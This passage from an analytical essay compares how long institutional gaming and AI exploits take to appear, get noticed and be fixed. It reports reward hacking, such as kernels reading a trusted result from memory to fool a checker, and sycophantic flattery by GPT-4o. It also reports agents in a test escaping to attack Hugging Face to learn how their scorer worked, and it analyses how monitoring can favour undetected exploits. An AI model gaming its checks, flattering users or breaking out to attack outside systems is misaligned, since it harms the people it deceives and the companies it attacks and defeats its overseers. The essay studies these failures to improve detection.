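For frauds exposed by auditors, the published totals and ratio imply seven cases among the former Andersen clients and 14 among the others, or 1.98 per cent of the first group and 0.58 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.29. Seven cases is a small number, but the 168 accounting restatements gave a similar ratio of 0.34. Pooling the two, the researchers' best estimate is that about a third of fraud comes to light in normal times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. They also estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average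 year.

"Fraud" here means alleged misconduct, because companies usually settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. The assumption that the groups were alike seems reasonable, since Andersen's clients had looked no more suspicious than other companies on eight measures before the collapse. The estimate also assumes that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud, which is less plausible, so the true share detected is probably lower than a third. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the detected share at a quarter and the proportion of large companies engaged in fraud at one in seven.

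| Case | Emergence time | Detection delay | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | About 2 years, from design to sale | About 6 years to the road tests, 7 to the admission | Several years of recalls and buy-backs |
| Chicago schools | At most 8 months for the rise after probation began; some cheating was older | About 4 years for that rise, though the city had evidence of cheating in the 1980s | About 2 years to the first sign of a decline |
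| English health targets | No more than about 3 years for the four-hour target | About 3 years or more in some waiting-list cases | Unknown |
| Corporate fraud | No estimate | No average; about two-thirds apparently never comes to light | No estimate |

### Slow to start, or slow to come to light?

Chicago is the clearest case. If the early analysis is right, the extra cheating appeared at the first opportunity, and officials then took about four years to learn how common it was. Volkswagen took two years to bring cars with its software to market, but it was also designing a whole engine in that time. The deception then lasted six years.

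Chicago's teachers could respond to probation only once a year, when the exam was given, but they needed far fewer attempts to start cheating than the small language model needed to learn to overwrite its tests. A teacher can work out in advance that changing an answer will raise the score, without discovering it by trial and error. More capable models may also need fewer attempts, because they too can reason about how to raise a score before they try anything.

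An exploit that emerges early can leave time to catch it, as the cheating in Chicago's schools did, but nobody there used that time. Most of the delay came before anyone looked. Schools sent their answer sheets to a central office every year, and the records that exposed the cheating went back to 1993. When the researchers analysed them, they needed about a year to develop the method and four months to investigate, according to The Chicago Maroon.

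Chicago already retested about 100 classrooms each year, at first chosen mostly at random and later those with the largest gains. Yet Jacob and Levitt knew of only one time in the previous decade that the city had disciplined anyone for cheating on the exam. The school board's chief attorney told The Chicago Reporter that she could recall two, and that proving such cases usually took an eyewitness. Pupils also tended to do worse on retests that didn't count, so a lower score could have an innocent explanation.

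It is therefore hard to say when the detection delay ended, because officials could suspect a classroom of cheating in May and still have no case they could act on. Control groups helped them make a case in 2002. The randomly chosen classrooms lost only 2.3 points, so lack of effort could not explain a drop of 16.

Some of the delay was unavoidable. The original method used the following year's scores to check whether a gain had lasted, so it couldn't identify a cheating classroom until a year after the exam. The researchers didn't have those scores when they chose classrooms to retest in 2002, so the city probably retested more classrooms whose pupils had really improved, particularly in maths.

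### What delays recognition, and what logs change

When an organisation reports its own results, or an inspector always measures them in the same way, there may be no independent measure of the outcome. Volkswagen's regulators tested its cars in detail, but under conditions that the software could recognise. Testing the cars on the road revealed the problem without anyone having to understand the software. In Chicago, a supervised retest also provided an independent measure.

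AI developers have this problem too, even with complete logs, because a record of how a model wrote a report doesn't show whether the report is right. But a developer that does have a second measure can apply it far more widely than Chicago could. The city's budget allowed for at most 120 retests, although the researchers estimated that about 200 classrooms cheated each year. Trained staff had to visit each school three to four weeks after the first exam and test children who knew that the result wouldn't count. A developer can run fresh tests of a model on thousands of tasks in a day, and forgetting or boredom won't affect the results. The main danger is that the model, like the Volkswagen software, behaves differently when it detects a test.

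Developers also have more freedom than employers to make their tests unpredictable. Manheim suggests keeping metrics secret, adding some randomness, or choosing the measure after people have done the work, but he warns that this can seem unfair and damage trust. Employers have to take that risk seriously, but a developer can hide half its tests from a model without negotiating with workers.

Overseers may also benefit from the inflated numbers. A school system that finds cheating has to explain why its earlier results looked so good. Levitt told The Chicago Maroon that it was surprising for a school system to let him in, since it had little to gain, and officials in California had not given him access to their data. Even in Chicago, principals at schools with many suspicious classrooms resisted the retests. The city limited the number of retests at any one school, and in a few cases principals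 and parents refused them.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, similarly found that employees, journalists and the regulators of particular industries uncovered much of the reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection did not depend mainly on the obvious watchdogs, such as investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator.

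AI companies share this conflict of interest, because high scores help them sell models. Their logs make checking easier, but most people with access to the logs work for the company. An outside researcher who suspects that a model exploited its tests during training usually can't observe the training, whereas a school inspector can visit a classroom.

Insiders often know about gaming long before an overseer does, but they may have good reasons to keep quiet. A Chicago teacher who believed that colleagues cheated told The Chicago Reporter, "You don't snitch." A principal could dismiss many of the city's new teachers at will. Dyck and colleagues found that people were more likely to report corporate fraud when they had access to information or stood to receive money for doing so. Concern for reputation was generally a much weaker motive, except among journalists covering large cases.

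AI developers mostly avoid this problem with the model itself. A monitor can read the commands an agent ran whether or not the agent reports them, so no colleague has to risk a job by testifying. But employees may still hesitate to tell a manager that the company's best result came from an exploit, even with a log as evidence.

Gaming is also hard to see when it consists of many small acts. Jacob and Levitt tested their detection method by altering answer sheets themselves and checking how often it flagged the classroom. They changed a run of consecutive answers in the crude version and scattered the changes in the sophisticated one.

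| Simulated cheating | Caught when crude | Caught when sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 answers for a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% |
| 6 answers for half the class | Less than 60% | 34% |

The method almost always caught extreme cheating, such as six changed answers for every pupil. It missed most small-scale cheating because test scores vary so much from year to year that a modest boost doesn't stand out. Looser thresholds would have caught more of it, but would also have flagged more honest teachers. In the researchers' simulations, a good teacher who raised half the class by six questions had a 2 per cent chance of being flagged as a cheat. The estimate of 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and it leaves out subtler methods such as giving pupils extra time.

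Evidence of small exploits is easier to pool for a model than for teachers, because every copy of the model has the same tendencies and a developer can combine the results of all its attempts. Each Chicago teacher who cheated had to be caught separately, using the answers of a few dozen pupils. Suppose a model passes about half of its tasks, and an exploit raises its pass rate on familiar tests by one percentage point compared with fresh tests of equal difficulty. The developer would need about 45,000 independent attempts on each set for the gap to reach three standard errors, which is quite feasible for an AI company but far too many for a school.

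Pooling works less well when the exploits differ from task to task. A model might flatter one user, leave out an awkward result for another, and skip a tedious check for a third. Each habit could be too rare to affect the overall pass rate, and a monitor designed to detect one might not recognise the others. The fresh tests would also have to measure the part of the work the model was neglecting.

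Whether gaming is caught can depend a lot on how officials check for it. In one small example from Chicago, officials received anonymous tips about four classrooms that hadn't looked suspicious enough for the statistical method to select. Their reading scores fell by an average of 6.8 points on the retest but stayed well above average. Four classrooms are too few to show whether the tips were right, but the informants may have noticed something that the answer sheets didn't reveal.

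### The cases nobody caught

A list of detection delays leaves out exploits that haven't been detected. For example, suppose 100 organisations start gaming a metric on the same day. Half use a crude exploit that inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching each year, and half use a subtle one with a 5 per cent chance. The crude exploits would last two years on average and the subtle ones 20, so the overall average would be 11 years.

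After five years, inspectors will on average have caught about 48 of the crude exploits and 11 of the subtle ones, after a mean delay of about two years. About 40 organisations will still be gaming undetected, nearly all of them with the subtle exploit. A researcher who collects every known case would miss these organisations and might reasonably conclude that gaming tends to last about two years.

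The bias is especially strong for AI because the systems are new. Nobody can have observed a seven-year delay in a model released last year. If the longest known delay is seven years in the car industry and seven months in AI, the difference may only reflect how long people have had to look. Companies also replace models often, so an exploit can disappear with an old model before anyone recognises it, or pass to the new one and remain hidden.

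Famous cases are biased in the opposite direction. If a hospital manager notices an altered waiting list within a week and corrects it, nobody writes a paper about it. Volkswagen's deception became notorious partly because it lasted so long and affected so many cars. A collection of scandals therefore overstates how long gaming lasts before people catch it, though it also omits the gaming they never catch. This may be much of the reason people think of institutional gaming as slow.

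The Arthur Andersen study compares rates of exposed fraud across all the companies in its sample, so it doesn't rely on scandals. It still can't measure how long the hidden frauds would have lasted. Dyck and colleagues tested whether the new auditors had only brought forward discoveries that someone would have made later anyway. If so, there should have been fewer frauds left to find at Andersen's former clients between 2004 and 2006, but their rate was not significantly different from that of the other companies. This suggests that the extra scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, although the test, which had only 53 cases for one measure, would have missed a modest difference.

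An AI developer could run the same comparison without waiting for a scandal. It could have experts examine a random sample of its stored logs far more thoroughly than usual, then compare the rate of exploits they find with the rate that routine monitoring reports. Random selection would remove the worry that one group cheated more than the other. If the routine monitor correctly flags exploits in 0.5 per cent of logs and the experts find them in 2 per cent, the monitor catches at most about a quarter. But the comparison would still count bad work as honest if both the experts and the monitor missed it.

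## Which AI exploits were caught only after they had left the laboratory?

Without such a comparison, the best evidence about what developers' checks miss comes from the exploits that got past them. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 range from a comical verbal habit to an attack on another company. They took between a few days and several months to be discovered, and the developer was often not the first to notice.

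### A habit that grew from version to version

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, mostly in metaphors. The company didn't find this especially alarming, and it says the habit may have started earlier.

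The goblins multiplied again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked for the source. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" instructed the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblins. These figures imply that goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest:

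(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78.

The instruction to be playful explained only part of this. Around March 2026, staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

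The reward was a proxy for a playful style, and including a goblin was an easy way to raise it. This is only a mild exploit, because a single goblin is harmless and can even be charming, but a worse habit could spread in the same way.

OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, but the same model writes in every personality. As mentions of goblins increased in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in the others. Suppose goblins initially appear in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers and in 1 of every 10,000 others. If training triples both rates, goblins will appear in 234 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers, which someone might notice, but in only 3 of every 10,000 others.

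Developers also reuse a model's answers as training examples for a model to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. If those examples mention goblins, a model can pick up the habit of mentioning them without being rewarded for it. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

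A simplified example shows how a small bias can build up. Suppose a developer has a model write two answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the higher score, and trains the next model to imitate the answers it kept. A share q of the answers contain a certain tic, and an answer with the tic beats one without it 60 per cent of the time. Among the answers the developer keeps, the share with the tic is

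q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q) × 0.6.

When q is small, this is about 1.2q, so the tic becomes a fifth more common each round. If one answer in 1,000 has the tic at the start, the first round adds only one more in every 5,000. But the tic's share doubles in about four rounds and grows by 175 per cent in fewer than six. If the score had no bias, the 60 per cent would be 50 per cent and the share would not change.

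A control chart would easily have caught the rise in goblin mentions if someone had plotted that word. Suppose that 100 answers in every million normally mention a goblin, varying by chance with a standard deviation of about 10. A rise of 175 per cent takes the count to 275, more than 17 standard deviations above the average. Plotting every word would also set off alarms for many real changes that don't matter, because a new model differs from the previous one in many ways. OpenAI had measured the goblin mentions in November and decided they weren't urgent.

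The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes its opening: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The instruction made an exception for creatures that were clearly relevant.

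An instruction like this suppresses a habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction and bring back the goblins. If a company starts training a new model before staff have found the cause of a habit in the old one, the habit can pass to the new model.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI took months to explain the goblins, but a year earlier it had recognised a more harmful exploit within three days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

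According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Other changes improved how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

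Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff test the model by talking to it, and tried the update on a small number of users. The automated test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the update, but some of these testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some of the company's researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users and go ahead with the launch.

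The user trial was a weak check on this exploit. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much people use the model. Flattery can improve all three measures, and OpenAI had also trained the model partly to improve the ratings. A bigger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The testers' unease was a better guide, but this is easier to see afterwards. Suppose that one update in 20 is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about every bad update and about 30 per cent of the good ones. If the company held back every update that made testers uneasy, it would delay about a third of all updates, and only 15 per cent of those delayed would be bad. Extra testing might still be worth the delay, because waiting a few more days would have done OpenAI little harm in this case. But OpenAI doesn't say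 in its account how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to tell how strong a warning the company ignored.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

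Few institutions could undo a policy this fast. Even so, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the update had given one in a thousand of them a single piece of harmful advice, that would have made 500,000 cases in less than a week. OpenAI hasn't published such a count, and the real figure could be much lower or higher.

Restoring the old version solved the immediate problem. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, let bad behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good, and invite some users to try certain updates early. These measures address the mistake directly, and the sycophancy tests are the sort of repair that optimists expect. The company also acknowledged that it can't predict every problem, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle ones.

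### Speed-ups that outsiders couldn't reproduce

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built a system called the AI CUDA Engineer to speed up kernels, the small programs that do calculations on the graphics processors used for AI. A language model wrote many versions of each kernel, and the system kept the fastest ones that gave the right answer. In February 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the company's claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI.

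Outsiders tested the kernels and couldn't confirm the gains. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, described Sakana's system as in effect marking its own homework. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* explains one of the exploits behind the gains. To check a new kernel, Sakana's program ran a trusted kernel, then the new one, and compared the results. The trusted kernel left its answer in the computer's memory. The new kernel picked up that memory and returned the answer without doing any calculation, so it was extremely fast and its answer was always correct.

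Sakana had missed this cheat, and it thanked the outside reader who found it in a public statement. *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of notes on the project, dates the statement to 22 February 2025. The reader could find the cheat because Sakana had published the kernels themselves. If the company had released only its speed measurements, outsiders would have had much less evidence to examine.

Repair took longer. Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), traced much of the trouble to KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks for testing kernels written by AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already found problems with about 40 of the tasks. In some, the correct answers were very small numbers, and a kernel that always returns zero will pass if every correct answer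 is smaller than the error the checker tolerates. Other tasks produced almost the same output whatever the input, or tested only one size of input.

Lange and colleagues ran a newer version of their system on 200 of these tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the flawed tasks, the average dropped to 1.49. The improvement over ordinary code was therefore less than a quarter as large as it had first seemed. Some fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times, so even one could distort the average. If 199 kernels ran 1.49 times as fast and one fake appeared to run 120 times as fast, the average would be 2.08.

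A fake kernel that passes the checks can also lead to more fakes. In the September version, the system shows the language model up to five earlier kernels that passed, ordered from slowest to fastest, so that it can learn from the best. A fake that passes would come last, as the example to beat. This can happen without any change to the model itself, whereas the goblins spread through retraining. In both cases, the developer fed an exploit back in as an example of good work.

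Sakana's new benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures speed in several ways. This makes the known exploits harder to repeat, but it doesn't correct what the company had already published. More than a year after the exploit came to light, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared a newer system with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. The fastest kernels are the natural ones to compare, but they are also the most likely to be fake. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct, checked it for gaming, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

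### Agents that reached another company

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff had detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

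The agents had been taking a test of hacking skills inside OpenAI, which had reduced some of their usual safeguards for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that around the end of May, an internal team had seen agents get onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Another internal alert went off on 19 July. OpenAI identified its agents as responsible for the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

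The detection delay in this case depends heavily on what counts as recognition. OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem in May and had the authority to stop the test in June, but they didn't understand how serious it was until 20 July. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since the first sighting, 12 days since the main attack began, and a week since its peak ended. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

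It took another five weeks to understand what the agents had been trying to do. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request and published a different explanation on 26 August. They told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce an answer to any task. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest work.

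A developer could stop agents from stealing answers by keeping the answers somewhere else, or by writing tasks that have no stored answers, but neither change would help against agents that try to find out how the scorer works.

OpenAI also found that the agents misbehaved most when they had plenty of time to work on tasks that might be impossible. This fits Prime Intellect's small experiments, in which a hidden reward had more influence when the model could earn little from honest work. Axios reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks by unintended methods. Some of the habits behind the attack may therefore have emerged in training, well before anyone saw them in May.

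By 28 July, OpenAI had deactivated the research model that led the attack and restricted access to it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part and later went on sale. The company tightened its monitoring and its controls on internet access, and in late August it was still holding back some of its work on new models.

OpenAI never meant to release the research model, but it reached another company's systems anyway. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. Developers usually think of release as the deadline for finding an exploit, but when an agent can act on the outside world during a test, they may have to catch its exploits before the test starts.

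### How the delays compare

| Case | First known appearance | Detection delay | Repair | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creature metaphors | By the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 | Weeks at most after launch for the habit; about 4 months for its cause | Began in March 2026; GPT-5.5 still needed a special instruction in April | Users and staff |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Release began on 24 April 2025 | 3 days from release | About 2 days | Users and OpenAI's monitoring, after some testers had felt uneasy |
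| AI CUDA Engineer | Before publication in February 2025 | Less than a month from publication | About 7 months to a new benchmark; the archive still needed screening in March 2026 | An outside reader |
| Hugging Face incident | May 2026; main attack from 8 July | Nearly 8 weeks from the first sighting; 12 days from the start of the main attack | Research model deactivated by 28 July; other changes took longer | Hugging Face, before OpenAI understood what had happened |

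None of these cases has a reliable emergence time, because the developers haven't published when each exploit first became common in training or testing. The detection delays are therefore minimum estimates. Sakana's system might have been using its memory exploit for an hour or for months before the company published its results.

Not every AI exploit in the table emerged quickly. The goblins became more common over at least three releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, and no single release made the problem look urgent. This was more like slow drift in a sales team than a model learning to overwrite its tests in an afternoon. A developer who compares each model only with the one before it could miss such a trend. Comparing each new model with one from a year earlier would make the trend easier to see, if the developer knew what to measure.

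A shorter delay in catching an exploit doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because an AI system can do far more in a day than a teacher or a car. The 12-day delay in the Hugging Face case was far shorter than the years that Volkswagen's software and Chicago's cheating went uncaught, but the attack had already peaked and ended by then. The response to the sycophantic update was quick, at three days, but the update still reached a huge number of people in that time.

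There is still a good case for optimism, because people found these exploits within days or months. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update almost immediately and gained new tools for auditing its models from its search for the goblins, and Sakana wrote a better benchmark. Each failure made a similar one easier to catch. In the two most harmful cases, people inside the company had seen warning signs beforehand, so the company could have done better by taking those signs more seriously. Forlini quotes OpenAI as saying that it has patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed, although some still get through.

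But OpenAI's claim covers only the hacks it has observed, and each of these four exploits had something that made it easier to detect. "Goblin" is an unusual word, and a great many people could notice it. The flattery was strong enough to annoy users. Anyone with the right hardware could time Sakana's kernels, and Hugging Face had its own security team with good reason to investigate.

Other exploits may have none of these advantages. Suppose a model learns to leave the most awkward finding out of its summaries of long documents, because people give higher ratings to summaries that tell a simple story. The summary would read well and contain no odd words that reveal the omission. The people who asked for the summary are best placed to notice what is missing, but they would have to read the whole document, which they wanted to avoid.

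## Does checking for exploits favour the ones the checks miss?

Suppose a developer removes every mention of goblins from its model's answers but never notices that the model leaves awkward findings out of its summaries. The model now has fewer exploits, but a larger share of them are hidden. Checks filter out the exploits they catch, so the ones left are harder to catch, even though no exploit has changed.

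Any imperfect check causes some filtering, which does no harm by itself. Checking could also have two more worrying effects. In adaptation, the optimised system changes so that checks catch its exploits less often. In developer selection, developers keep the models and training methods that look best on their checks, so they may keep one whose exploits are merely harder to see. These two effects can cancel out the benefit of checking or even reverse it, so the pessimistic argument is much stronger if they are common.

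### What filtering does to the numbers

Take a model with 80 crude exploits and 20 subtle ones. In each round of checking, the developer has a 90 per cent chance of catching any given crude exploit and a 10 per cent chance of catching any given subtle one, and it fixes whatever it catches. After n rounds, the expected number of exploits left is

80 × 0.1ⁿ + 20 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Round | Caught in this round | Crude exploits left | Subtle exploits left | Subtle share of those left |
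|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 74 | 8 | 18 | 69% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 95% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.08 | 14.6 | over 99% |

Three rounds of checks have removed 85 per cent of the exploits, but nearly all the rest are of the kind that the checks usually miss.

The number of subtle exploits has fallen too, so the developer is better off however harmful each one is. If each does ten times as much damage as a crude one, total damage still falls by about 48 per cent, though this is a much smaller improvement than 85 per cent.

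The developer caught 74 exploits in the first round and about two in the third, but almost 15 remain, and it would need another 26 rounds to bring the expected number below one. The drop in catches could therefore mislead the developer into relaxing its checks or giving the model more freedom too soon.

If all the exploits were crude, each round would catch a tenth as many as the one before. Here the fourth and fifth rounds would catch about 1.5 and 1.3. The decline has almost stopped, which suggests a second group of exploits that are harder to find, but with numbers this small, chance could easily hide the pattern.

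The example also assumes, optimistically, that every round has a fresh 10 per cent chance of catching each subtle exploit. Repeating a check helps only if its mistakes vary from one round to the next. If the check can detect only two of the 20 subtle exploits, the first round would look the same, but further rounds would find no more.

### Is a partly working check a failure?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is most concerned about exploits that checks miss. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he describes the usual engineering process as building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. This process can't fix a problem that nobody sees. For example, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works perfectly and publishes the plans. They never think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and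 testing the generator as a power source wouldn't reveal whether it could.

Wentworth thinks one of the most likely failures is that an organisation sees some problems in advance, tries to train them away without dealing with their causes, and ends up with problems that are no longer easy to notice. This claim is about adaptation, so the filtering example isn't evidence for or against it.

He also considers the objection that companies constantly reward staff for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He replies that organisations do hide problems at every level, often unintentionally, and that outsiders tend to find out after a disaster. He thinks people have survived this only because twentieth-century technology made it hard to wipe out the species. The Chicago and Volkswagen cases support the first part of his reply. But humanity could have survived either because hidden problems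 are mild or because older technology limited the damage, so past survival doesn't provide much evidence about how dangerous hidden problems in AI would be.

The commenter who accused the essay of offering a false choice between success and failure suggested that correction can work more or less well, and that at some level it works well enough for humanity to survive. On this view, human feedback improves correction for a while and then stops helping. The commenter thought feedback would probably get correction to that level first, if developers didn't overuse it.

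The filtering example supports this objection. A process that removes 85 per cent of a model's exploits hasn't failed, and it may be all that an ordinary product needs. But the example also shows that the benefit runs out quickly.

When the commenter pressed him, Wentworth accepted that he was making a factual claim, that extra work on human feedback, beyond what companies would do anyway, would decide the outcome too rarely to matter. He put the chance that trial and error would fail for highly advanced AI close to 100 per cent, and supported this mainly with analogies. So his argument is valid, contrary to what the commenter had said, but it rests on an estimate that the essay doesn't establish.

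### A test that helped an infection to spread

The subtle exploits in the example survive but don't multiply. Swedish doctors encountered a case in which the survivors did multiply, involving chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterial infection. Sweden offers free testing and treatment for it. People who test positive are treated and stop passing the infection on, while people who wrongly test negative may go on infecting others.

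In 2006, researchers discovered a variant of chlamydia that was missing 377 letters of DNA. Abbott's and Roche's tests looked for the missing stretch, so they came back negative for the variant. Becton Dickinson's test looked for a different stretch and still worked. In *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) compared counties that had been using different tests.

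| Test used in the county | Positive results, early 2004 | Early 2005 | Early 2006 | Variant's share of cases after its discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 20–64% |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7–19% |

The first three columns of percentages cover the first half of each year. For the last column, the researchers analysed samples from 12 counties in late 2006 and early 2007, using additional tests that could recognise the variant.

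In the counties whose tests could not detect the variant, the official figures improved as it spread. The true number of infections became clearer when laboratories changed their methods. According to *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*, reported cases in Sweden rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, and experts interpreted the rise as a catch-up effect. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that tests had missed about 8,000 cases in 2006 and report that the failure led to complications including ectopic pregnancies and infertility.

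The variant lost the stretch of DNA through a chance mutation, and doctors relying on the tests then treated the ordinary strain but not the variant. If each ordinary infection led to one new infection on average and each variant infection led to 1.2, a variant that began as one infection in 1,000 would account for half of all infections after 38 rounds of transmission. A slight preference for goblins can build up in a similar way when developers retrain a model on its own favoured answers.

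Reinforcement learning can turn filtering into adaptation in the same way. A monitor penalises the attempts it catches, but those it misses keep their reward, so training makes similar attempts more likely. Over many rounds this changes the model, even though no single attempt changes in response to the monitor and the model doesn't need to know that the monitor exists.

In the Swedish comparison, nobody assigned tests to counties at random, so the variant may simply have started in a county whose test couldn't detect it. Dalarna, where it reached 64 per cent of cases, is a plausible candidate. Herrmann and colleagues also warn that missed diagnoses may not be the whole explanation, because the broader genetic type to which the variant belongs usually makes up only about 40 per cent of cases. The variant might have had some other advantage.

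Other evidence suggests that the tests were the main cause. The two groups of counties had almost the same rate of positive results in 2004, and afterwards the rate fell only where the tests missed the variant. Persson, Hammas and colleagues (2012), in *Decline of the new Swedish variant of Chlamydia trachomatis*, followed laboratory records until 2011 and found that the variant became less common after laboratories adopted tests that could detect it. A variant with a large advantage of its own should have kept spreading. Seth-Smith, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Co-evolution of genomes and plasmids within Chlamydia trachomatis*, sequenced the relevant DNA and also attributed the variant's success to missed diagnosis and lack of treatment.

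The way researchers discovered the variant is encouraging. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* describes how an unexpected 25 per cent fall in cases in Halland, a county on the west coast, led two researchers to run their usual Abbott test alongside one that looked for a different gene. Thirteen per cent of the samples were positive only on the second test. This test served as a held-out check, a measure of the intended outcome that nobody had used in training or selection. Doctors hadn't used it to decide whom to treat, so it had not favoured strains it couldn't detect.

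The researchers ran the second test only after they had become suspicious of good news, which took time. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* cites an estimate that the variant emerged between 2000 and 2002, so it may have been spreading for around five years by then. In 2008, Abbott and Roche introduced redesigned tests that each target two stretches of DNA instead of one, so a strain would now have to change in both places to escape detection. If one infection in a million had lost each target, and the losses were independent, only one in a trillion would have lost both.

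This repair applied only to the redesigned tests. In 2019, Finnish laboratories found infected samples that another commercial test had missed, probably because of a small change in the genetic material the test targeted.

### Training a model against a monitor

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied what happens when a monitor penalises a small model for overwriting its tests, which they had taught it to do in earlier work. They again used Qwen3-4B and the same coding environment, and added one environment in which the model answers patients' medical questions and another in which it writes short biographies. They ran each experiment ten times, with the training examples in a different order each time, because an exploit that appears in one run may not appear in the next.

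The researchers used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity as it wrote an answer. The other was a judge, a much larger language model that read the answer and rated how strongly it suggested reward hacking. Its instructions described reward hacking in general terms without mentioning the loophole. In the basic version of the coding experiment, the model lost three points whenever the monitor flagged its answer.

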